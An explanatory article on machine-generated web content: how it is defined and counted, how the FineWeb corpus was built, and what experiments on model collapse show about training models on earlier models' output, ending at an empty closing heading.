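# Deciding what machine-generated content to keep, delete or exclude from future training

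## Machine-generated content and the choices about it

Machine-generated content is text, images or sound produced by an AI system or another computer program. Programs were writing encyclopedia entries and translations long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the volume rose steeply after that. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Much of that text comes from public web pages. As chatbot output fills those pages, developers who gather text for a new model also gather the output of older ones.

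Site owners, archivists, judges, dataset builders and AI developers may each control some machine-generated content, and they now have to decide whether to delete it, exclude it from training, label it or leave it alone. The best-known reason for excluding it is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose accuracy or variety.

### What counts as machine-generated

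Machine-generated content is a broader term than AI-edited text, which a person drafted and a language model then revised, or synthetic data, which is machine-generated content made to train a model. Only that purpose distinguishes synthetic data, so a chatbot answer that is synthetic data in a developer's training set would be ordinary machine-generated content on a travel blog.

If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to polish it, the result is AI-edited, because the argument and first draft are the student's. But polishing can mean anything from moving a comma to rewriting the whole text, so researchers who need a boundary have to choose one. Open Pangram, a detector that the company Pangram released for research, scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies scores below 0.16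 as human, scores from there up to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) uses a single cutoff of 0.2. An essay that scores 0.18 therefore counts as AI-edited in the first paper and human in the second.

People also edit text that AI has drafted. One of the datasets in *MixDetect* (2026) consists of AI-generated passages that professional writers then edited. A thorough editor may leave little of the original wording. In the Axios article *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon, described the mixture of human and AI writing as "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy".

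In an unedited machine translation, a person supplied the facts and opinions, and a program chose every word. Such a translation counts as machine-generated because the definition depends on wording. That seems right for training, where a model learns from the words themselves, but less obviously right for a historian who wants to know what the original writer thought.

Not all machine-generated content is written by chatbots. Lsjbot, a program built by the Swedish Wikipedia editor Sverker Johansson, contains no language model. It fills article templates with facts from databases, mostly about living species and places. By 2013 it had produced about a million short articles across several language editions of Wikipedia. *Swedish Wikipedia's millionth article leads to protests* (The ed17 and Tony1, 2013), published in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reports that bots had created about 454,000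 of the Swedish edition's 1,044,000 articles by June of that year. Each was about four sentences long and carried a tag stating that a robot had made it.

In the dispute over these stubs, Johansson argued that "human minds should not be wasted on mind-numbing tasks", and that a second run of the bot could repair most errors. Achim Raschka, a German editor, objected that a stub which omits where a species lives or what it does helps nobody. Others worried, with reason, that small languages had too few people to expand the stubs. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, now has over six million articles, nearly all of them begun by programs, and 245 active users. None of these arguments concerned training data, but anyone who builds a Cebuano corpus from Wikipedia will get mostly template sentences. A rule against machine-generated text would remove these sentences even when they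 are accurate, while a rule against only language-model text would keep them all.

### From web page to training data

Companies seldom describe how they assemble a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a language model is first trained. The best public account is *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which records the effect of each step in building FineWeb, an open corpus made at the AI company Hugging Face.

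Collecting web text for training begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of whatever it can reach. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, does this roughly once a month and publishes the results. FineWeb draws on 96 of its snapshots. The archive never includes pages behind a login or sites that block the crawler.

The next step is text extraction, which strips out page code, menus and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus, and test models did better on text that the team extracted again from the raw pages. The team then applied a first set of filters: a blocklist of adult sites, a language classifier that kept pages scoring at least 0.65 for English, and rules against repetitive or low-quality text. That left about 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of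 a word). None of these filters checks whether a person or a machine wrote the page.

Deduplication then removed near-copies. The team broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computed 112 fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents counted as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agreed in any one group. If *s* is the share of sequences they have in common, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. Stubs from a single template may share enough wording to be removed as duplicates, whether people or machines wrote them. After some further filters, 15 trillion tokens remained for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next token in the text.

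The team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots together, working from the newest back to the oldest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones, and the resulting models hardly improved. So the team took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text they had kept and another on the text they had removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better, and the kept text had more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which they could do only because the original pages still existed.

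### Delete, exclude, label or keep

| Act | What it does | Who can take it | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Destroys a stored copy | Whoever holds the copy; a court can order it | Only if another copy survives |
| Exclude | Leaves content out of a training set while a copy exists somewhere | Dataset builders and AI developers; site owners, by blocking crawlers | Yes, for the next model, while the copy lasts |
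| Label | Keeps content with a mark of its origin or quality | Authors, site owners, archives, dataset builders | Yes, by correcting or removing the mark |
| Keep as is | Leaves content unmarked and available for training | Anyone who holds it, often by default | Yes for the collection; a model that has already learned from it needs retraining |

Deleting content from one place rarely removes every copy. A site owner who takes down a page does not control the copy in Common Crawl or in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages. Blocking a crawler leaves the live page up, but if the owner later rewrites that page, there may be no snapshot of the earlier version. Excluding a page from crawling can therefore lead to its unintended deletion.

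Labelling content lets later users decide what to do with it. The robot tag on the Swedish stubs gave readers that choice. RedPajama v2, a public dataset that Penedo and colleagues describe, gives it to developers. Its builders released 84 Common Crawl snapshots unfiltered, with labels recording each page's results on various quality filters and duplicate checks, so developers can ignore the label from any filter they distrust.

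### How much there is

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

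Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the team corrected for both. They treated pages from before 2022 as a control. Hardly any of those could contain chatbot text, so they counted a flag there as a false positive, meaning a human text wrongly marked as machine-written. They measured the rate of misses on test collections of known machine text. They then used a statistical model to estimate the share of machine-written pages most likely to have produced the flags they saw. Because the estimate covers only language-model text, a flag on an Lsjbot stub in a 2019 snapshot would count as an error.

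Machine text is spread unevenly across websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to them. On the most connected sites, a group of about 900 that includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which make up nine-tenths of all sites and consist of small businesses, local clubs and personal pages. The two least connected of the six groups account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in machine text since late 2021. The share also varied by domain, from 29.5% on .com sites to 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Most of each gap remained after the team adjusted for differences in language, page length and other traits.

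The figure was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The non-English figure is less reliable because the main detector identified only 36% of non-English machine-generated text in tests.

Other counts give quite different totals, partly because they measure new pages. The web still holds decades of older writing, so the machine-generated share of everything online will be lower than the share of what appeared last month. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages by the date on which the Internet Archive first saved them, and found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), the marketing firm Graphite looked only at new English articles and "listicles" (articles written as lists), and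 found that 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 were mostly machine-written.

| Count | Pages covered | What it counts | Treatment of detector error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | Corrected both ways | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | Corrected both ways | 32.8% |
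| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | Raw flags | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Generated or substantially edited | Raw flags | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | Raw flags | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly machine-written | Average of three detectors | 49.9% |

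Pew Research Center's two figures show the effect of page age within a single study. The figures would be consistent if a little under 30% of English pages were published after ChatGPT's release. This is only a rough check, because 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

Graphite also found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth was speeding up. Both findings can be true. If machines write half of all new articles each year, their share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages replace old ones, but a steady share of new articles would not make that rise speed up. The acceleration, if real, probably comes from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as business sites, or from owners who rewrite old pages with a chatbot.

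The gap between the two estimates for English pages remains hard to explain. Pew found 10% and Visokay and colleagues found 32.8%, a month apart, using the same archive and the same main detector. Correcting Pew's figure for detection errors does not close the gap. If the detector catches 72% of machine text, as it did in one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, a raw 10% implies a true share of (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or just under 13%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the choice of pages and text. Visokay and colleagues discarded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and 42% of all captures failed their test for usable text. They also removed menus before scoring, whereas Pew scored the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, menus included, which could make a page look more human. Their cut-off was also looser, flagging 4.5%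 of English-only pages from before 2022, against about 1% in Pew's samples. Until somebody runs both procedures on the same pages, any estimate from a tenth to a third is defensible for English.

These four studies are also not independent of each other, because all of them rely at least partly on Pangram's detectors. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector of another design, but it did little better than chance on actual web pages, so their estimate still depends mainly on Pangram. The rising trend and the ranking of .com above .org above .edu and .gov look solid, but the exact level seems uncertain.

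Looser definitions produce higher figures. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) lists among its references a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, whose title gives a figure of 74%. That figure is for new pages that "include" AI content, and a single paragraph might be enough to qualify. According to Axios, the European police agency Europol estimated in a 2022 report that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. No count of text comes near that, but all the counts leave out images, and those based on Common Crawl miss most social media, so the share among images and on social media could be very different.

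### The argument for exclusion

The case for keeping this material out of training rests on four premises:

1. Machine-generated content is plentiful in the sources from which developers take training data.
2. Training on it makes later models worse.
3. Dataset builders can identify it.
4. Removing it costs less than it saves.

On the evidence above, the first premise holds for the open web, but the prevalence figures cover what a crawler collects, before filtering and deduplication produce the corpus. Those steps might remove a larger or smaller share of machine text than of human text, and none of the figures shows which.

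A large share of machine text does not establish harm either. Dolezal and colleagues write that a 35% share turns model collapse from a theoretical risk into "an empirical concern". That share does show that future models will be exposed to a lot of machine text, but it takes training experiments to find out how the text affects them.

The premises also have to be about the same material. An experiment in which successive generations of models learn from raw chatbot output might support the second premise for that output but provide no evidence about a polished essay or a species stub. If a detector then flags the essay along with the raw output, the third premise covers material that the second doesn't, and the human writing lost as a result should be counted among the drawbacks in the fourth.

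Even if all four premises hold, they support only excluding the content from training. The case for deletion also requires that the stored copy have no other use worth the cost and risk of keeping it. People who hold data are poor judges of how it will be used later. Visokay and colleagues could measure their detectors' false positives on real web pages only because Common Crawl had kept its snapshots from 2019 to 2021. Common Crawl collected those pages before ChatGPT existed and before anyone needed a sample of the web without its output.

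## What happens when a model is trained on its own output

The second premise of the argument for exclusion is that machine-generated content makes later models worse. Most of the early evidence for this comes from closed loops, in which researchers train a first model on human data and use it to generate a new dataset, usually of the same size. They train a second model on that dataset, a third on the second model's output, and so on. Each dataset replaces the one before it, so only the first model is trained on human data.

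Training each model on the previous model's output loses information because each dataset is only a sample of what the previous model could have produced. If a rare word is missing from the sample, the next model can't learn it. Other errors build up too, but sampling alone is enough to cause damage.

### Two small examples

Suppose the data are *n* numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², a measure of spread. The model is a mean and a variance, both estimated by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. The estimated variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie a little closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate tends to be too small, with an expected value of (1 − 1/*n*)σ². If each later model is trained on *n* fresh draws from the previous model's curve, the expected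 variance shrinks by the same factor each round and is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗσ² after *t* rounds. With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of σ².

Most runs lose more variance than that, because random fluctuations in the estimates multiply from round to round and a few runs with a large variance raise the average. The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ², but the median still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the spread goes to zero with either formula, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to *n*.

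Suppose a text model only counts words, and a certain word makes up 1 in 1,000 of the words it is trained on. If the model generates 1,000 words, each has a 0.999 probability of not being that word, so the probability that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, again about 37%. The next model, trained on that output, gives the word a frequency of zero and can never produce it. If the word does appear, it faces a similar risk in the next round. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, the chance that the word has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

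Common words are much safer. A word that appears λ times in the original data has at least a 1 − exp(−λ/*k*) chance of surviving *k* rounds, so one that appears 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A larger sample makes any given word more likely to survive, but it also contains more words that appear only once or twice, so some of the tail (the rare words, facts and styles) is always at risk.

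Biologists have long studied this process as genetic drift, the random loss of rare gene variants in a small population. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that the word-counting loop matches the standard model of drift exactly. The chance that two randomly drawn items differ is multiplied by (1 − 1/*n*) each round, the same factor as in the bell-curve example. After enough rounds, only one distinct item is left.

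Neural networks reproduce their training data less exactly than a word-counting model does. Gilestro repeatedly trained several small networks on their own output. An image network concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds. Two networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than they would have through drift alone, because they gave some probability to items missing from their training data, although some of the surviving items were spurious. The rule that a lost item cannot return is therefore strictly true only of the counting model. A real language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it might produce a lost word again, though it would presumably use it poorly.

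### Three sources of error

The *Nature* paper at the centre of this debate, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), describes three errors that build up over the rounds. The main one comes from finite samples, as in both examples above, and disappears as the sample size approaches infinity.

Another error comes from a model that is too limited to represent the data. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, the curve will peak in the gap between them, however much data there is. On its own, this error arises only in the first round, because the next bell curve can fit the first one's output perfectly.

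The remaining error comes from imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the training algorithm may favour worse solutions. The three errors can also interact. A more flexible model may fit the true pattern more closely, or it may fit the noise in its sample and pass that noise on to the next model.

Generating the data can also add error, even when the model learns perfectly. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise step by step, and they have to stop slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. A trace of noise remains, and the next model learns it as part of the picture. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that this leftover noise alone makes the models drift. Fine detail disappears first, and as the share of fresh data approaches zero, the output approaches pure noise. The bell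 curve in the earlier example shrinks to a point instead, so different errors can push a closed loop in quite different directions.

Some closed loops may not decay. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a theory in which successive learners settle on a stable, structured dataset, though the theory covers only very simplified networks.

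### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta that was already old when the paper appeared. They fine-tuned it (trained the existing model further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process until they had nine models after the first. They ran the whole experiment five times.

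Each model's score was its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text.

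The models trained on generated text did worse, but the paper is unclear about how much worse. It describes a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If those were the models' scores, the later models would be better than the first, so the phrase presumably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. That roughly fits Shumailov and colleagues' chart, which has a scale from 35 to 60. Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

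In a second version, the team mixed a random tenth of the original human text into each round and found only minor degradation. This version also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the human text from that of the extra training. Keeping the human text probably explains most of the improvement.

The models' output changed in two ways. Later models wrote more passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, which suggests that their output narrowed towards the most common patterns. They also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. In the paper's example, the prompt is about medieval church towers. The first model continues with churches in the Perpendicular style, and the ninth model after it lists jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This is only one sample, and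 the perplexity scores are better evidence about the models as a whole.

To test whether repetition caused the degradation, the team reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, so repetition alone was not the cause.

Two features of the design probably had opposite effects on the results. Each round began from real Wikipedia passages, which kept the models on human topics, so the loop was never fully closed. The team also generated text by beam search, which follows the five most probable continuations at each step and outputs the best. This discards improbable wording, so it cuts off much of the tail before sampling error has any effect. It is hard to say how much each feature mattered without experiments that change one at a time.

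Fine-tuning also leaves most of the original model's knowledge in place. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained language models from scratch in a closed loop, and they too found that variety fell over the generations.

### The same loop with images

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image models in closed loops, starting each one from scratch. They trained the first StyleGAN2 model, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and each later model on 70,000 generated faces. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's output grew stronger with each generation. They did the same with a diffusion model and 60,000 handwritten digits. By the tenth generation the digits were illegible, and the ten groups of digits had merged into one.

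The team measured quality and variety separately, and both fell when they sampled from the models without bias. They then made each model favour its most typical images, as people who use image generators often do. Quality held or improved, but variety fell faster. Someone looking at a few of these images might see nothing wrong, because the loss of variety shows only across the whole set. Text could have the same problem, with each article in a batch reading well but all of them reading alike.

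Sampling error is probably not the main cause of the damage to the faces. For a bell curve with *n* = 70,000, five rounds would reduce the expected variance by less than 0.01%, yet the StyleGAN2 models were visibly worse after five generations. The comparison is loose because photographs are far more complicated than a bell curve, but it suggests that distortions introduced by the network itself, such as the cross-hatching, did much of the harm. Using more images per round would not necessarily prevent those distortions.

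### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether these results show model collapse depends on what the term means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 papers. Three concern a model's average error on real data, four concern changes in the range of its output, and one concerns the benefit of additional training data. The table applies them to the OPT-125m experiment without original data.

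| Definition of collapse | Did OPT-125m collapse? |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Unclear, since the term has no agreed threshold |
| Error rises at all, compared with training on real data | Yes |
| Error grows without limit over the rounds | No, it levelled off |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Output narrowed, but not to zero |
| Extra data help less than real data would | Not tested |
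| Whole categories of real data vanish or blur together | No, according to Schaeffer and colleagues |
| The tail of the real data vanishes | Disputable |
| Models produce things foreign to the real data | Yes |

The levelling off comes from Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of the 2023 preprint of the study, where perplexity rose at first, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That would reassure a developer who wants to know whether models will become useless, but not one who wants the best possible model, since a 50% rise in perplexity is a large loss.

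Schaeffer and colleagues also say that the tail did not vanish in this experiment, but that claim needs more evidence. The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as we would expect if rare material were disappearing. A perplexity score averaged over a whole test set can hide losses on rare words.

Whether the bell-curve loop collapses can depend on the definition of collapse. Dividing by *n* or by *n* − 1 when estimating the variance hardly changes a single estimate, and the spread vanishes either way. With *n* − 1, however, the average squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean grows without limit, because a few runs keep a large variance and their means drift far away. With *n*, it levels off at σ², the variance of the original distribution. Both loops therefore collapse if the definition is based on loss of variety, but only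 the loop with *n* − 1 does if it is based on unlimited error.

Researchers have disagreed in this way about real experiments. In another test, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real faces and added generated ones each round. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as failure because the models had got worse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same chart that the models had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

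The term has not become much more precise since. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines model collapse as performance that degrades as generated data build up, and adds that recovery is nearly impossible. A small rise in error would meet that definition, but a developer who still has the original data can recover by training a new model. Recovery is impossible only if nobody has kept the lost material. "Collapse" alone is therefore a poor reason to exclude anything, and a dataset builder needs to know which loss a study measured and how large it was.

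### From closed loops to real training

A closed loop can show which errors build up, which material disappears first, and how settings such as beam search or biased sampling affect the result. Some of these effects might be too small to see if every round included human data. It is sensible to treat a closed loop as a worst case, as Alemohammad and colleagues do with their fully synthetic one.

A closed-loop experiment, which uses only machine text after the first round, can't show how much harm machine text does in an ordinary pretraining corpus. About a quarter of crawlable web pages contain some machine text, and there is no reliable way to scale the damage down from a closed loop to an ordinary corpus. Developers also rarely throw old data away. As Schaeffer and colleagues put it, after a model finishes training "the entire internet is not deleted". Experiments that keep the earlier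 data generally find much milder effects.

Datasets have also grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that fast enough growth in sample size can limit the damage even in a closed loop. When the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve with known variance 1, the expected squared error after a first round with *n* samples is 1/*n*. If every later sample is twice as large as the one before, the total never exceeds 2/*n*. The guarantee holds only if growth continues, and a large training bias requires even faster growth.

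Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the word-counting loop, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of its variety. For a dataset the size of the public web, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse. This seems a sound answer to fears that AI will soon destroy itself, but it is much weaker as a general reassurance, because the calculation includes only sampling error and leaves out faults like the cross-hatched faces. Rare material would also disappear long before everything else, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of it to be lost, though they don't know how much.

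The usual closed loop also has a single line of models, while the web collects output from many. Mixing their output might help, since one model may still produce what another has lost, but it might also make the models more alike. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites evidence that collapse comes faster when a fixed body of data is concentrated in fewer models, but also that models converge when they learn from each other's output.

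Real training could come closer to a closed loop where human text is scarce. This might happen with the Cebuano Wikipedia, where programs started nearly all the articles. It would also happen at a company that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own output and discards its earlier data. Deleting old human text would have the same effect on a larger scale, because later developers could no longer use it.

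## Whether keeping human data prevents the damage

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training successive models. In replacement, the closed loop, developers drop the original data after the first round. In accumulation, each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model. If each round adds as much output as there was original data, the original data make up a tenth of the training set by the tenth model and a hundredth by the hundredth.

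### Ten rounds of regression

Their clearest result is for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each of the *T* original examples has *d* independent inputs and a label, which is the true weighted sum plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these examples, then relabels the same inputs using its estimated weights and fresh noise of the same variance. The next model learns from the new labels.

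A model's error is the expected squared gap between its predictions and the true weighted sum. For the first model, it is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). Under replacement, the *n*th model's error is *n* times the first model's. Under accumulation, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times the first model's, a factor that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

With replacement, each model keeps all the error of the one before and adds a new error of the same size. With accumulation, the *i*th batch is only 1/*i* of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the weights 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error.

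Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might explain the difference. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a form of replacement in which the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The error then grows more slowly than under ordinary replacement, but still without limit.

| Training data for the tenth model | Error relative to the first model |
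|---|---|
| Latest output only, as much as the original data | 10 |
| Latest output only, ten times as much | 2.93 |
| Original data plus nine batches of output | 1.55 |
| Original data only | 1 |

With 100 examples, 10 inputs and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.11. The tenth model's error is 1.12 under replacement and 0.17 under accumulation. Accumulation therefore limits the harm, but the tenth model's error is still 55% higher than the first's, despite ten times as much data, because the generated labels contain no new information about the true weights.

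### Language models trained on children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on small language models. They trained each model from scratch with a single pass over TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. The model then generated an equally large set of stories, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. The table gives perplexity on held-out original stories, converted from the losses in the paper.

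| Model | First round | Fourth round, replacement | Fourth round, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 5.5 | 9.3 | 4.9 |

By the tenth round of replacement, the GPT-2 model's perplexity had reached 18.4. When the team made GPT-2 favour more likely words when generating the stories, the tenth model under replacement had a perplexity of about 19,000. Under accumulation, the same change had almost no effect on the fourth model, whose perplexity was still about 5.8.

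The accumulation models did better than the first model, probably because they trained for longer, as one pass over a larger dataset takes more steps. A side experiment with a fifth of the stories supports this. One pass over that fifth gave a perplexity of 12.9, and adding three rounds of machine output lowered it to 9.8. Three passes over the same original stories, with no machine output, gave 7.3 with less training. At this scale, at least, training again on the original text was a better use of computing time than training on generated text.

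GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so these runs contain no human text. They show that keeping the original data helps when it comes from a better source than the model being trained. That should apply to human text too, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Accumulation also helped other kinds of model. In a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, error stayed roughly flat over eight rounds. In a model of celebrity faces, error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces also seemed to lose glasses and other accessories, so rare features can evidently disappear even when a model still trains on every original photograph. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier image experiment by other researchers that went badly despite accumulation, apparently only when each round added twice as much output as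 all the data gathered so far.

### When each model sees only a sample

When data accumulate, the training set keeps growing, and so does the compute needed for training. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, therefore tested a workflow that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. If every round adds 10,000 items and each model trains on 10,000, the tenth model's sample includes about 1,000 original items.

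They used three tasks on which earlier researchers had found collapse, and began by comparing replacement with full accumulation. The simplest task was the bell-curve loop with *n* numbers per round. Under accumulation, the spread no longer vanishes, and the expected variance settles at sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*) times the original. For *n* = 100, the expected variance settles at 98.4% of the original. The expected squared error of the mean rises from 1% of the original variance after the first fit to 1.64%, again a factor of about π²/6.

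Another task was kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. Sampling from the result scatters the points a little further each time, so replacement gradually blurs the estimated distribution. Accumulation kept the loss fairly stable. For some datasets it worked better than training on the original points alone, because the generated points filled gaps between them. In the simplest version of the method, however, the loss may still grow very slowly without limit unless the user chooses the width of the bumps carefully.

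For the language task, the team fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of answers to instructions. The loss rose under replacement but not under accumulation.

With fixed-size samples, the loss on all three tasks was between the other two results. It usually levelled off at a higher value than under full accumulation. The same happened in regression and in pretraining on TinyStories. Estimating an average shows why the loss can level off. Each model's estimate has some fresh sampling error, but each new batch is a smaller part of the pool and shifts the pool's average less, so the errors don't build up indefinitely. The squared error stays below about 3.3 times its first value, which is twice the limit for full accumulation.

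Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the number of original examples matters more than their share of the training set. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on many mixtures of original and generated examples. The number of original examples explained 59% of the variation in loss, and their share explained 34%. With 1,024 original examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 generated ones improved the model. With more than 1,024 original examples, adding generated ones almost always made the model worse, and removing all the generated examples sometimes helped more than doubling the original data did.

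This is good evidence for excluding machine text when a developer has plenty of original data. But it comes from fine-tuning a small model on its own output, and text from a stronger model might do less harm.

### Why more data can stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion. They find that as little as one synthetic item per 1,000 can stop larger datasets from improving a model. They also study linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. The real labels follow the true weights and the synthetic labels follow somewhat different ones. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is roughly

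σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² is the average squared gap between the synthetic rule and the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can never fall below *p*²*c*².

That floor depends heavily on the synthetic share. Suppose σ² and *c*² are both 1. With one synthetic item per 1,000, the floor is one millionth, and the two terms are equal only at a million examples per input. If a quarter of the items are synthetic, the floor is 0.0625, and the terms are equal at 16 examples per input. The figure of one in 1,000 is correct but easy to misread, because the loss at that share is tiny. An imperfect filter could also be very useful. Under the formula, removing nine-tenths of the synthetic items from a dataset that is a quarter synthetic would lower the floor about sixtyfold.

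The error floor follows from assuming that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows and that the synthetic labels stay equally wrong. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the generated labels are wrong only because earlier models had limited data, so a larger original dataset makes the labels more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues also count a model as collapsed if its error stops falling as data are added, which could easily happen even when error stays bounded across a series of models.

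Text from chatbots probably contains some errors that a larger training set would not fix, such as habits introduced when developers tune a model to be agreeable. An error floor therefore seems plausible for language models, but its height can't be calculated from the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of children's stories and machine imitations of them. Even moderate shares of imitations slowed the improvement that came with more data. The team expects an eventual plateau, but the runs didn't reach one. As with TinyStories, a language model had written the "real" stories.

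Using a bigger model doesn't reliably help. In the theory, poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, although this can reverse once a model is very large relative to its dataset. Giving synthetic items less weight removes the floor only if the weight falls to zero, and a developer can do that only by knowing which items are synthetic.

Dohmatob and colleagues use "synthetic" for any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so their theorem isn't specific to machine-generated text. A human-written page full of mistakes could raise the error floor, and an accurate generated page might not.

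### Conditions for accumulation to work

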